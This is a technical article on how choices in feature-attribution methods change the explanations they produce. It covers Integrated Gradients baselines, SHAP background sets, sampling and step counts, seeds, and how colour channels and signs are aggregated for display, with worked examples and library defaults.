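A blurred baseline mostly highlights edges. Take a row of pixels with the values 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, and blur it by averaging each pixel with its two neighbours. Only the two pixels at the step differ from their blurred values, by −1/3 and 1/3, so only they receive attributions. The inside of an evenly coloured object would likewise get almost no attribution, even if the network relied on its colour. Sturmfels and colleagues also write that this baseline favours fine detail.

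The maximum-distance baseline removes this blindness, but it can give opposite signs to two pixels that look identical. It replaces a pixel of 0.49 with white and a pixel of 0.51 with black, so with a weight of 1, their attributions are −0.51 and 0.51. Sturmfels and colleagues raise a different objection, that this baseline contains a lot of information about the original image and so doesn't represent missing information.

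Random noise replaces each pixel with a value unrelated to the image. Some pixels happen to be close to their replacement and score near zero, so a single noise image produces a speckled map. Averaging over many noise images removes the speckle, but in a linear model the average equals the attribution from the mean of the noise, which is mid-grey. Mid-grey pixels then score near zero even if they matter to the prediction, as pixels matching any other single-colour baseline would. The equality doesn't hold in a deep network, where the gradients depend on the baseline, but the user still has to choose a reference.

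Gaussian noise centred on the input is a poor baseline for a similar reason. The noise raises each pixel as often as it lowers it, so the differences between the input and the baseline cancel, and a linear model's average attributions are all zero (ignoring the clipping of values outside the valid range). In a deep network, any average attribution that remains reflects the function's curvature, which users rarely want to know about.

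Baselines can also come from real images. Expected Gradients averages Integrated Gradients over baselines drawn from a distribution such as the training data. Sturmfels and colleagues ask whether this only postpones the problem, since someone now has to choose the distribution. *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) reports that Expected Gradients often overestimates the importance of irrelevant background. That paper proposes a competing method, but the effect is plausible because a background that differs from most training images is also far from most baselines.

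### Alternatives for text

A language model receives words or parts of words, called tokens, as identification numbers. Those numbers are arbitrary, so a path from token 500 to token 0 would pass through hundreds of unrelated tokens. Alibi, for example, therefore computes Integrated Gradients at the embedding layer, which turns each token into a vector of numbers. The baseline is then a vector for each position, and there are three common choices:

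- **A zero vector** is easy to supply, but it usually corresponds to no token, so the network has never processed it in training.
- **The padding token** fills up short texts. Transformers normally hide padding from the attention layers, so a baseline made of visible padding is also unfamiliar to the network.
- **The mask token** exists in models such as BERT, which learn by guessing hidden words. It comes closest to meaning "some word stands here", but most text-generating models have no such token.

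Suppose a linear classifier sums a contribution from each word, with 3 for "good", 1 for "movie" and 0.5 for "the". With a zero vector as the baseline, the attributions equal these contributions. If the baseline is instead the padding vector, and the classifier gives that vector a contribution of 1, the attributions fall to 2, 0 and −0.5. The order stays the same, but "movie" now appears irrelevant and "the" appears to count against the class. In a deep network, the order can change as well.

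The baseline must also either keep or replace the special tokens that mark the start or end of a text. If it keeps them, they receive zero attribution and the words receive all of it. If it replaces them, they can receive large attributions that mean little to a reader.

### SHAP's background set is a distribution of baselines

In SHAP, the $K$ rows $z^{(k)}$ of the background set take the place of a single baseline, and $v(S)$ is the average output over them:

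$$v(S) = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} f\bigl(x_S, \, z^{(k)}_{N \setminus S}\bigr)$$

For a linear model, the Shapley value is $w_i (x_i - \bar{z}_i)$, where $\bar{z}_i$ is the average of feature $i$ in the background set. Suppose a lender's model adds 0.1 points for every thousand dollars of income, and an applicant earns 50,000 dollars. If the background set contains all applicants, with an average income of 40,000 dollars, income gets an attribution of +1. If it contains only approved applicants, with an average of 60,000 dollars, income gets −1. Both attributions are correct because they compare the applicant with different groups.

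*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) treats the background distribution as part of the quantity that SHAP estimates. Drawing a new sample of rows from the same population adds sampling error, which shrinks as the sample grows. Switching to another population changes the quantity being estimated, so adding rows will not remove the difference between the two results.

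Summarizing the background set can also change the attributions that Kernel SHAP estimates. Kernel SHAP is slow with a large background set, so users often replace the rows with a few cluster centres found by K-means. A cluster centre is an average and may not resemble any real row. Suppose a model has one feature and outputs 1 when its value is above 0.6 and 0 when it is below. If half the background rows have the value 0 and half have 1, the average output is 0.5, and an input of 1 gets an attribution of 0.5. If a single cluster centre at 0.5 replaces these rows, the average output is 0 and the attribution doubles to 1. A linear model's attributions would not change, because the weighted cluster centres have the same average as the rows.

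Hwang and colleagues measured the effect on a credit dataset with 45,000 rows and ten features. They compared explanations that used 100 randomly sampled rows or 100 k-means cluster centres as the background with a reference that used the whole training set. The k-means explanations varied much less between runs than those from random sampling, but they were three to eight times as far from the reference. For a decision tree, 89 per cent of the k-means explanations differed from the reference in their top three features by more than a threshold derived from randomly perturbed rankings, compared with only 6 per cent for random sampling. Low variation between runs therefore doesn't show that an explanation is close to the one the full training set would give. Hwang and colleagues note that for some neural networks, the reloaded model's outputs differed between the sampled and reference runs,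 so the background may not fully explain those distances. This problem doesn't affect the decision tree result.

The formula above fills in absent features independently of the present ones. The alternative is to fill them in conditionally, with values typical given the present features. For example, a model might compute $f = x_1$ and never use $x_2$, on data in which the two features are always equal and have mean zero. The attributions at the input (2, 2) are as follows.

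| Filling | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 2 | 0 |
| Conditional | 1 | 1 |

Under conditional filling, knowing $x_2$ is enough to infer $x_1$, so the two features share the credit. Someone who wants to know what the model computes would consider the second row wrong, but it might suit someone who wants to know which information in the data predicts the output, such as whether a postcode predicts a credit decision as well as the income that the model uses.

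Independent filling creates combinations that never occur, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of work experience, and the model's output for such a person may be arbitrary. Conditional filling avoids impossible combinations, but it needs an estimate of how the features depend on each other, which is hard to get with many features. Hwang and colleagues rightly call the handling of absent features a modelling decision, which more computation can't settle.

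### Baselines on the decision boundary

Morasso and colleagues propose a general rule for choosing a baseline. For a network with two classes, they define the best baseline as a point that

1. lies on the decision boundary, where both classes have a probability of one half;
2. lies within the range of the training data;
3. is the closest such point to the input.

The Informed Baseline Search algorithm searches for boundary points step by step. It starts from a data point and moves towards a randomly chosen example of the class that currently has the lower predicted probability. The step is larger when the probability is further from one half, and the search stops when the probability reaches one half. For two-feature data, the boundary points it found coincided with those of SplineCAM, an exact method that only works in two dimensions.

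Morasso and colleagues then computed Integrated Gradients from different baselines. When the baseline was the closest boundary point, all attributions were positive, both with two features and with simulated brain images in which 53 of 5,290 pixels carried information. A random baseline produced both positive and negative attributions. They regard the all-positive attributions as more accurate, partly because a path from a distant point can cross the boundary several times and add up unrelated gradients.

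The positive signs are weak evidence, because they follow from the definition. In a linear model, the shortest path to the boundary is parallel to the weight vector, so $x_i - x_i' = t \, w_i$ and each attribution is $t \, w_i^2$, which cannot be negative for the predicted class. To see what is lost, let the score be $2x_1 - x_2$, with the boundary at a score of zero, and let the input be (3, 1).

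| Baseline on the boundary | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 6 | −1 | 5 |
| (1, 2), the closest point | 4 | 1 | 5 |

The network has no preference between the classes at either baseline. Because $x_2$ has a negative weight, it lowers the score relative to the zero baseline, as it rises from 0 to 1, but raises the score relative to the closest boundary point, as it falls from 2 to 1. Morasso and colleagues recommend examining the average gradient and the distance separately so that the direction of each effect remains visible.

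The closest boundary point also depends on the units. If $x_2$ is measured in units one tenth as large, its value becomes 10 and its weight −0.1. The attributions from the closest point then change from 4 and 1 to 4.99 and 0.01, while those from zero stay at 6 and −1. Standardizing the features would set the units, but the attributions would still depend on that convention.

Morasso and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only Integrated Gradients and only synthetic data. With 1,000 classes, the user would also have to decide which classes the boundary should separate. Because each input gets its own baseline, two patients' attributions no longer share a reference, and an average over a hospital's patients would be hard to interpret. The rule is best suited to the narrower question of which features move an input across the nearest boundary.

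### Twelve baselines on two networks

The most recent comparison suggests that the choice between constant colours sometimes matters little. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026) tested twelve baselines on ResNet101, a convolutional network, and EVA-02, a transformer. The table shows how well the maps matched the outline of the labelled object, measured by intersection over union (the area covered by both map and object, divided by the area covered by either) and averaged over a range of thresholds.

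| Baseline | EVA-02 | ResNet101 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.132 | 0.162 |
| Ones | 0.121 | 0.157 |
| Random colour | 0.125 | 0.156 |
| Channel mean | 0.123 | 0.156 |
| Channel median | 0.123 | 0.156 |
| Uniform noise | 0.091 | 0.166 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.032 | 0.158 |
| Blur | 0.097 | 0.154 |
| Shuffled pixels | 0.052 | 0.164 |
| Shuffled windows | 0.027 | 0.137 |
| Scrambled magnitudes | 0.042 | 0.163 |
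| Scrambled phases | 0.058 | 0.161 |

The constant baselines (the first five rows) scored within about 8 per cent of the zero baseline on EVA-02 and 4 per cent on ResNet101. The other baselines' scores depended on the network. Gaussian noise cut the score by three quarters on EVA-02 but by only 2 per cent on ResNet101. Uniform noise gave the best score on ResNet101 but lowered the score by 31 per cent on EVA-02. Someone who tested only ResNet101 would conclude that the choice of baseline hardly matters.

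Even the constant baselines differed in how far the map moved when Myana and colleagues changed the input slightly. On ResNet101, a random-colour baseline increased the largest movement from 0.00009 to 0.011, more than a hundredfold, while on EVA-02 it made almost no difference.

These results don't carry over directly to Integrated Gradients, because Myana and colleagues tested their own variant, called ERIG. It divides the path into steps and splits the change in output at each step among the pixels:

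$$a_i = \sum_{k} w_i^{(k)} \, \bigl( F(x^{(k)}) - F(x^{(k-1)}) \bigr)$$

The weights $w_i^{(k)}$ depend on the squared gradients and sum to 1. The factor $x_i - x_i'$ doesn't appear, so a pixel that matches the baseline colour can still receive credit. This removes the main reason Integrated Gradients is sensitive to the baseline's colour, so the constant colours should have similar scores.

Myana and colleagues call their zero baseline black, but whether it is depends on the preprocessing. If the inputs were normalized, zeros and ones would be two shades of grey, and the agreement between the two baselines would be less informative.

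### Whether a neutral baseline exists

Many of these proposals aim for a neutral baseline, one that contains no evidence for any class. Sundararajan and colleagues recommended checking that the network's score at the baseline is close to zero, which takes one call to the network. If the class score is 10 at the input and 6 at the baseline, completeness means that the attributions sum to only 4, and the evidence behind the other 6 doesn't appear in the map.

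Common baselines often fail a stricter version of this test. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) tested image classifiers on images made entirely of baseline values, which should produce nearly equal scores for all classes. For most of the baselines tested, the network still confidently predicted particular classes, even though a plain or noisy image can look empty to a person.

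Picard and colleagues studied baselines mainly for evaluation metrics, but their two requirements also apply to attributions. A baseline should remove information, which they measured by the drop in class scores. It should also keep the image similar to those the network normally processes, which they measured by the distance to the nearest such image in the network's internal representation. None of the existing baselines did both. Those that removed more information also produced images less like the network's usual inputs, and filling the gaps with a generative inpainting model didn't solve the problem.

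Picard and colleagues compute a baseline for each network. An optimizer searches for an image that sets all activations in the second-to-last layer to zero. The class scores then equal the constants of the last layer, so the closer those constants are to each other, the more neutral the baseline is. They report that this baseline balances the two requirements better than existing ones. However, two networks would have different baselines, so a difference between their maps could come from the baselines as well as from what the networks learned.

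Even if neutral baselines were easy to find, a model can have many of them, and they can produce different explanations. In the example with the score $2x_1 - x_2$, every point on the boundary is neutral, and two of those points gave $x_2$ attributions of opposite sign. Some questions also call for a baseline that is not neutral. A rejected applicant who asks what set them apart from successful applicants needs a background set of approved loans, which the model should score highly.

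## Step counts, sample counts and random seeds

Once a user has chosen the baseline or background set, the attribution formula has one exact answer, which software usually approximates. Integrated Gradients evaluates the gradient at fixed points on the path, so a rerun returns the same result with the same error. Kernel SHAP, LIME and SmoothGrad draw random samples, so their errors change from run to run. Rerunning the code therefore shows sampling variation, but not whether Integrated Gradients used too few steps.

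### Too few integration steps

For a model with one input, $f(x) = \max(0, x - 0.9)$, a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, the exact attribution is 0.1 because the output rises from 0 to 0.1. The gradient is 0 below 0.9 and 1 above it, and the software has to estimate its average from a few points.

With five equal steps, the midpoints are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. None is above 0.9, and PyTorch sets the ReLU gradient to 0 at the kink, so the attribution is 0. The right endpoints are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. Only the last is above 0.9, so the attribution is 0.2.

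| Integration rule | 5 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Midpoints | 0 | 0.1 |
| Right endpoints | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Gauss-Legendre | 0.118 | 0.098 |

Captum uses 50 Gauss-Legendre steps by default. This rule places its points closer together near the two ends of the path and gives them unequal weights. With $n$ points, it is exact for every polynomial up to degree $2n - 1$, which makes it extremely accurate for smooth functions. The gradient of a ReLU network jumps, however, and most of the advantage disappears at a jump. (Fifty midpoints are exactly right here only because 0.9 happens to fall on the border between two steps.)

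The convergence delta, which is the sum of the attributions minus the change in output, shows the error in this example. It is −0.1 for five midpoints, as large in magnitude as the change in output itself, and about −0.002 for 50 Gauss-Legendre steps.

A small delta is weaker evidence than it looks, because errors in different features can cancel. Consider

$$F(x_1, x_2) = \max(0, x_1 - 0.9) - \max(0, x_2 - 0.9)$$

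at the input (1, 1) with a zero baseline. The exact attributions are 0.1 and −0.1. Five midpoints give 0 and 0, and five right endpoints give 0.2 and −0.2. The delta is zero in both cases, although every attribution is wrong. Doubling the number of steps and comparing the attributions themselves is a better test, since it would expose both errors.

How much a delta matters also depends on the change in output. A delta of 0.01 is only 0.1% of the change if the score rose by 10, but half of it if the score rose by 0.02.

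Google Cloud requires users of its explanation service to set the step count themselves. Its documentation recommends starting at 50 and increasing it until the sum of the attributions is close enough to the change in output. The service allows at most 100 steps, which may be too few for some networks. Captum's documentation gives no such limit, and its `internal_batch_size` setting splits the steps into smaller batches, so extra steps increase running time rather than memory use.

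### Ten reruns on up to 100 networks

Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2023) measured how much attributions vary between reruns in *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning*. They trained 100 small networks on each of three tabular datasets and 20 on news articles, varying only the random starting weights within each dataset. They kept the networks whose accuracy was within 5 per cent of the best, which left 99 for Dry Bean, 100 for Breast Cancer, 51 for Ionosphere and 20 for the news articles.

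For every network and test input, the study computed ten explanations each with SmoothGrad, Kernel SHAP and LIME, and averaged the Euclidean distances between all pairs of explanations from the same method. Integrated Gradients has no sampling variation, so the study measured how much its attributions changed from one step count to the next. The table shows the average distances for Kernel SHAP.

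| Dataset | Features | 25 samples | 50 samples | 75 samples | 125 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry Bean | 16 | 0.61 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| Breast Cancer | 30 | 82,800 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Ionosphere | 34 | 102,000 | 1,810 | 0.20 | 0.13 |

The networks output probabilities, so the attributions for one prediction should sum to a number between −1 and 1. On that scale, 0.61 is a large distance between two runs, while 82,800 is meaningless. The standard deviation across the Breast Cancer networks was about 167,000, twice the average, so a minority of networks probably produced most of the total.

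The other methods were much steadier. LIME's average distance at 25 samples was at most 0.16 on any dataset, and SmoothGrad's was at most 0.03. Integrated Gradients changed by less than 0.004 on the tabular datasets when the step count rose from 25 to 50. On the news articles it changed by 0.07 on average, with large differences between networks.

SmoothGrad's distances shrink with the square root of the sample count, as errors in averages of random samples usually do. On Breast Cancer, the measured distance was 0.0253 with 25 samples and 0.0114 with 125, close to the 0.0113 this rule predicts. Halving the distance therefore takes four times as many samples.

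Müller and colleagues conclude that users need to tune the sample count for each network, not just for each dataset. They base this on how many networks had settled at each sample size. Their stated rule counts a network as settled once the next larger sample fails to halve the distance. SmoothGrad's average distances never halve from one sample size to the next, so nearly every network should count as settled at 25 samples, but the study lists none as settled at that size. The distances are therefore firmer evidence than the counts.

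They also judged Captum's defaults, which they give as 25 samples for Kernel SHAP and 50 for LIME, too small for many of the networks. The Kernel SHAP default was still 25 in Captum's source code in June 2026. Captum's documentation page *KernelShap* shows 25 in the function's signature, which sets the default, but gives 50 in the text below it. For LIME, Captum's default was 25 in 2025, so the figure of 50 is out of date or came from a similar line of text.

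The example on Captum's Kernel SHAP page uses 200 samples, eight times the default, for 16 features. DEEL-AI's *Kernel Shap*, which documents the version in Xplique, lists a default of 800 samples.

### More unknowns than equations

Müller and colleagues note the huge Kernel SHAP distances but don't explain them. The explanation below is an inference from Captum's source code.

Kernel SHAP fits a linear regression with one unknown weight per feature and one unknown constant, and each sample provides one equation. Therefore, 25 samples can be enough for the Dry Bean dataset, which has 17 unknowns, but not for Breast Cancer, which has 31.

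Suppose two features are either both present or both absent in every sample, and together they raise the output by 0.5. Attributions of 0.25 and 0.25 fit the samples perfectly, but so do 1,000 and −999.5. Captum fits Kernel SHAP with ordinary linear regression, which doesn't penalize large weights. Its LIME implementation uses Lasso, which does. This probably explains why LIME's attributions stayed steady with equally few samples, though they could still be wrong.

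Rounding errors are a plausible reason the numbers are so large. Having too few equations leaves the answer undetermined, but that doesn't fully explain the size of the numbers, because a solver could still pick the smallest coefficients that fit. Captum always includes the complete input and the baseline among its samples, and gives each a weight of 1,000,000 in the regression, compared with 1 for every other sample. Such unequal weights make a nearly unsolvable system more sensitive to rounding.

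The count fits the Breast Cancer results, where the distances became normal at 50 samples. Ionosphere has 35 unknowns, but its average distance at 50 samples was still 1,810. Random samples can repeat each other or fail to separate some features, so 50 samples don't guarantee 35 useful equations. *Shapley Values* (2025), which studies the accuracy of sampled Kernel SHAP, kept only sets of random samples that determined every unknown, even for an example with just four features.

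The news articles fit less well. They average 43 words, yet the distances were in the millions at 100 samples and didn't fall to 1.7 until 150. Unless many articles had more than 100 tokens, or the software padded them to that length, something else must have contributed.

Kernel SHAP can enumerate all feature subsets instead of sampling them at random. *RelShap* (2026) describes the algorithm as doing this when the requested number of samples exceeds $2^M - 2$, the number of subsets of $M$ features excluding the empty and full ones. That threshold is 1,022 for ten features and 65,534 for 16. Captum's code has no such step. Even with three features, which leave only six subsets to evaluate, Captum draws them at random, so its attributions can differ between runs.

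Choosing some subsets systematically and drawing the rest at random doesn't remove the variation either. *Shaping Up SHAP* (2023) used Kernel SHAP this way to explain one Dry Bean example three times with identical settings. The four features selected as relevant differed between runs, which the paper attributes mainly to the random subsets.

### Separate seeds for the model and the explainer

SHAP has another source of randomness, the choice of background rows. Hwang and colleagues used one random seed (the number that starts a random number generator) to train the model and another to draw 100 background rows, a number common in SHAP's tutorials. They changed one seed while holding the other fixed, and compared all ten pairs among five runs for each prediction.

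The experiment covered four tabular datasets and five kinds of model, including a small neural network and FT-Transformer, a transformer for tables. Kernel SHAP evaluated up to 1,024 subsets of features per prediction. That is enough to cover every subset for the three datasets with eight or ten features, so their variation between runs with a fixed model should come from the background rows. German Credit has 16 features, so its results also vary with which subsets are evaluated.

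Hwang and colleagues measured Euclidean distance, the Jaccard distance between the top three features (one minus their overlap), and rank-biased overlap. They compared each measure with a reference scale from a random model. For Euclidean distance, the random model divides a total attribution of $T = 0.4$ among the features twice, independently. The typical distance between the two results is

$$T \sqrt{\frac{2(1 - m)}{\kappa + 1}}, \qquad m = \rho^2 / r + (1 - \rho)^2 / (d - r)$$

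where $d$ is the number of features, $r$ the size of a leading group, $\rho$ that group's average share of the total, and $\kappa$ controls how little the shares vary. For the ranking measures, the random model shuffles a common ranking, and each additional pair of features out of order makes a result less likely. Hwang and colleagues tried a range of parameters for each model and used the lowest reference value as the threshold.

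These thresholds are not equally strict. With ten features, the lowest value of the formula is about 0.125. On the ten-feature dataset, Give Me Some Credit, explanations from random background rows were on average 0.006 to 0.010 away from those that used the full training set, so an explanation would have to change far more than that to cross the threshold. The threshold for the top three features is low enough that replacing one feature crosses it.

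It is therefore unsurprising that almost no pairs crossed the Euclidean threshold while many crossed the top-three threshold. Hwang and colleagues present this contrast as an illusion of stability. They are right that small changes in value can reorder a ranking, but the unequal thresholds exaggerate the contrast. The raw frequencies in the table are easier to interpret. They show how often two runs of Kernel SHAP on the same FT-Transformer differed.

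| Dataset | Rows | Different top three | Different top feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 988 | 28% | 4.4% |
| Diabetes | 392 | 30% | 5.9% |
| ACS Income | 45,960 | 24% | Not reported |
| Give Me Some Credit | 45,000 | 49% | 42.9% |

On the first two datasets, the top feature usually stayed the same between runs, and most changes were in second or third place. On Give Me Some Credit, the top feature differed between two runs in more than 40% of comparisons.

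On the two small datasets, retraining generally changed the explanations more than new background rows did, though not for every model. On the two large datasets, new background rows changed them more, probably because models trained on more data resemble each other more, while the background set always had 100 rows.

Explanations generally varied more between runs for uncertain predictions, with probabilities between 0.4 and 0.6, but high confidence did not guarantee a stable explanation. On the Give Me Some Credit dataset, explanations for predictions with a probability above 0.9 or below 0.1 were sometimes less stable for several kinds of model. Hwang and colleagues suggest that the attributions for these predictions are small and close together, so small errors change their order.

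One German Credit applicant, with a 94 per cent predicted probability of being a bad risk, was an extreme case. The top three features differed in all ten comparisons between the five runs, and the number of existing credits ranked anywhere from second to eleventh. For the median applicant in the same dataset, three features stayed in the top three in at least four of the five runs.

CTE, which selects background rows to represent the whole training set, reduced changes in the top feature on Give Me Some Credit from 42.9 to 32.0 per cent, but was slightly worse than random rows on German Credit and Diabetes. K-means backgrounds gave steadier explanations, but on Give Me Some Credit, 78 to 90 per cent of those explanations had different top three features from the full-background reference, depending on the model.

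On Give Me Some Credit, raising the number of random rows from 100 to 1,600 reduced changes in the top three features from 49 to 19 per cent. A linear model helps explain why the improvement is slow, because 16 times as many rows cut the variation between runs only by a factor of four. If 1,000 dollars of income adds 0.1 points to a credit score and incomes have a standard deviation of 20,000 dollars, the average income of 100 random rows has a standard deviation of 2,000 dollars. The attribution for income then varies by about 0.2 points between runs. With 1,600 rows, it varies by 0.05 points.

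Using the whole training set as the background removes this variation. Changes in the top three fell to zero on Diabetes, where Kernel SHAP also covered every subset. On German Credit, 9 to 13 per cent of comparisons with neural models still differed, and these differences must come mainly from the random subsets.

Kernel SHAP has a seed for drawing those subsets, but Hwang and colleagues found that the seed had no effect when the algorithm sampled subsets instead of enumerating them. Someone who sets and reports this seed could still get different attributions on a rerun, and would find out only by running the code twice.

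Kernel SHAP explanations varied more between runs in a separate test on heart data with 278 features. Each explanation kept ten features, the default limit in newer versions of SHAP. Two runs shared only about five of their ten features, and their top three differed in 78 to 84 per cent of comparisons.

More computation would help, but it takes a lot of time. One run on the 9,000 test predictions of Give Me Some Credit took about 24 hours on a single data-centre GPU. Explaining 9,000 predictions with 100 background rows and 1,024 subsets requires more than 900 million model evaluations.

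### Rankings for a whole dataset

Many users average the absolute attributions over a dataset and report only the resulting feature ranking. These rankings can stabilise with little data. In *ϕ-Table*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) compared SHAP rankings based on 50 explained rows with a reference based on up to 600, using random forests on seven datasets. On average, the top five features overlapped by 92 to 100 per cent, and the rank correlations were between 0.96 and 1. The comparison did not include a deep network.

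Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *An empirical study of the effect of background data size*, tested a neural network that predicted deaths in intensive care. They drew 100 random background sets of each size. With each set, they used SHAP's DeepExplainer to explain the network's predictions for 13,476 admissions, then ranked the patient variables. To compare two rankings, they divided each into quarters. The table gives the average overlap between matching quarters and a score for how often the same variables were next to each other in the same order. Both measures equal 1 for identical rankings.

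| Background rows | Overlap of quarters | Order within quarters |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.87 | 0.43 |
| 500 | 0.90 | 0.56 |
| 1,000 | 0.92 | 0.64 |

Even 100 rows were enough to identify roughly which variables mattered most, but their exact order was still unstable with 1,000 rows. The top and bottom quarters of the ranking were more stable than the middle.

The average over more than 13,000 admissions still varied because every explanation in a run used the same background set. An unrepresentative set shifted all the explanations together, so averaging could not cancel the error. Kim and colleagues instead varied the number of explained rows, and differences between rows do average out.

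Averaging absolute values can also make an irrelevant feature look important. If a feature's true attribution is always zero but each estimate has normally distributed random error with standard deviation $s$, the average absolute value approaches about $0.8s$, not zero, as the number of rows grows. Only more accurate attributions remove this false importance.

Giving some features more samples than others can help when ranking the features in a single prediction. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (2024) compared ordinary Shapley sampling, which gives each feature the same number of samples, with an adaptive method called StableSHAP. It explained 30 neural network predictions 50 times with each method, using the same amount of computation for both. StableSHAP kept the error rate for the top two and top five features below the chosen limit of 10 or 20 per cent. Ordinary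 sampling made more errors and often exceeded the limit.

### SmoothGrad's noise level and sample count

SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. More copies make the software's estimate of the average more accurate, but they can't correct a poor noise level, because the noise level determines which average the software estimates.

The model $f(x) = \max(0, x - 0.9)$ illustrates the difference. At $x = 0.85$, the plain gradient is 0. With a noise level of 0.1, a noisy copy of the input lands above 0.9, where the gradient is 1, about 31 per cent of the time, so the exact SmoothGrad attribution is 0.31. With a noise level of 1, the exact attribution is 0.48. At the lower noise level, five copies give an attribution of exactly 0 in 16 per cent of runs, and the standard deviation between runs is 0.21. With 50 copies, the standard deviation falls to 0.07.

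For SmoothGrad, Smilkov and colleagues recommended noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the input's range and saw little improvement beyond 50 noisy copies of the input. The documentation for Captum's version, *NoiseTunnel*, lists defaults of five copies and a noise level of 1. Whether this noise level is suitable depends on how the user scaled the pixels.

| Pixel scaling | Captum's default noise as a share of the range | Noise level by the original advice |
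|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 100% | 0.1 to 0.2 |
| −1 to 1 | 50% | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| ImageNet normalization, red channel | 23% | 0.44 to 0.87 |
| 0 to 255 | 0.4% | 26 to 51 |

The default noise level is close to the recommended one for normalized ImageNet photographs. The same noise overwhelms the photograph if pixels range from 0 to 1, and hardly changes the gradient map if they range from 0 to 255. Whatever the scaling, the sampling error is about three times as large with five noisy copies as with 50.

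Other libraries follow the original advice more closely. InterpretDL uses 50 copies and a noise level of 0.1, and DEEL-AI lists 50 copies and 0.2 for Xplique. Xplique's value is a fixed standard deviation, so its size relative to the input range also depends on the scaling. It is 20 per cent of the range for pixels from 0 to 1 but less than 5 per cent for normalized ImageNet photographs.

Users can also apply Captum's noise to Integrated Gradients, but the result then has both sampling variation and the fixed error from too few steps. Captum then returns a convergence delta averaged over all noisy copies. Positive errors in some copies can cancel negative errors in others, so the average can be closer to zero than the deltas of the individual copies.

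### What a seed does not control

Fixing the seed makes a random method repeatable, provided the library uses that seed, but it doesn't make the attributions more accurate. A user who runs Kernel SHAP with 25 samples and a fixed seed gets the same poor estimate every time, and the identical results can hide the problem. The same seed may produce different random samples in another library or in a newer version of the same one.

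Some variation comes from the hardware. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can affect the result. In 32-bit arithmetic, $(10^8 + 1) - 10^8$ gives 0, while $(10^8 - 10^8) + 1$ gives 1. A graphics processor (GPU) divides long sums among many parallel threads, and in some operations the order in which it adds the partial results varies between runs. Setting a seed doesn't remove this variation, because it doesn't come from a random number generator.

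The resulting differences are normally tiny, but they can sometimes grow. If a hidden unit's input is almost exactly zero, a rounding error can switch its ReLU on or off and change the gradient. If two features are nearly tied, the error can swap their ranks. A regression with too few equations can amplify the error much further. PyTorch has a setting that enforces deterministic algorithms. It usually slows computation, and it raises an error for operations that have no deterministic algorithm.

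Larger differences usually have other causes. If the user forgets to switch a network from training to evaluation mode, dropout layers keep turning off random units, and even a plain gradient changes on every run.

Hwang and colleagues' sampled and reference runs also showed this larger kind of mismatch between neural networks' outputs. They recovered each output by adding the attributions to the explanation's base value. For one FT-Transformer, the recovered outputs differed by up to 0.216 on a scale from 0 to 1. Hwang and colleagues don't identify the cause, but rounding alone is unlikely to produce such a gap. For the tree-based models, the outputs agreed up to rounding error.

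## From scores to a picture: signs, aggregation and display

Two users can avoid all of these differences, obtain identical attributions for the same photograph, and still see different pictures. The three colour-channel scores for each pixel still have to become one value, and there are several ways to do that. Take two pixels with these red, green and blue scores:

$$A = (0.6,\ -0.5,\ -0.1), \qquad B = (0.2,\ 0.1,\ 0.1)$$

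| Way of combining the channels | Pixel A | Pixel B |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0 | 0.4 |
| Sum of absolute values | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Euclidean norm | 0.79 | 0.24 |
| Largest absolute value | 0.6 | 0.2 |

Pixel A vanishes from the map with a plain sum, but is about three times as strong as pixel B with any of the other three aggregation methods.

### Combining colour channels

For Integrated Gradients, summing the channels is well justified because it preserves completeness, meaning that the pixel totals still add up to the change in output. Pixel A's total of 0 means that its red channel raised the output as much as its green and blue channels together lowered it, not that the network didn't use the pixel.

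If the six numbers are gradients, each row of the table measures a different effect on the score. The sum gives the effect of brightening all three channels equally. The sum of absolute values gives the largest effect when each channel can move by one unit in either direction, and the Euclidean norm gives the largest effect of a colour change of length one. Making pixel A redder raises the score, even though brightening it has no effect.

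Captum's plotting function, `visualize_image_attr`, sums the channels and then, by default, takes the absolute value of the total. Captum's gradient method, Saliency, returns absolute values by default. If the six numbers are gradients, the default call and plot give 1.2 and 0.4. Setting `abs=False` in Saliency to keep the signs changes these to 0 and 0.4, reversing their order. Captum's Integrated Gradients keeps its signs, so plotting it next to Saliency with default settings compares two kinds of aggregation as well as two methods.

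Other software combines the channels differently. Xplique's *Saliency Maps* documents a function that takes the largest value over the channels, as Simonyan and colleagues did. *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation* (2019) follows the SmoothGrad recipe for every method it compares, taking absolute values before summing over the channels, whereas Captum sums first.

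Alber gave an early demonstration that such steps matter. In one figure, SmoothGrad maps made with absolute gradients look clearly different from those made with squared gradients. Squaring increases contrast because a score half as large as the maximum appears at a quarter of the strength. Another figure shows one explanation in several display styles. Alber's code sums signed channels for the red-and-blue heatmap but absolute values for the grey map, so pixel A would be neutral in the heatmap and bright in the grey map. A third style keeps the 50 highest-scoring superpixels and blacks out the rest, however the scores are distributed. Alber provides pictures without measurements, which show that these choices can change a map but not how often they change a conclusion.

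### Signs

By default, Captum's image plot shows absolute values on a scale from white to blue, so a region that counts strongly against the class looks the same as one that counts strongly for it. The `sign` setting can restrict the plot to positive or negative scores, or show both on a scale from red to green. Seldon lists the same absolute-value default for Alibi.

Some plots leave out negative evidence. In the R version of LIME, the *plot image* function hides regions that count against the class unless the user sets `show_negative = TRUE`. TruLens' *Visualization Methods* describes a mask that by default uses only positive scores and blurs them before display.

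Dropping signs also affects numerical comparisons of maps. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) calculates Spearman correlations both with and without absolute values. In the extreme case, where one map is the other with every sign reversed, the correlation is −1 with signs and 1 without.

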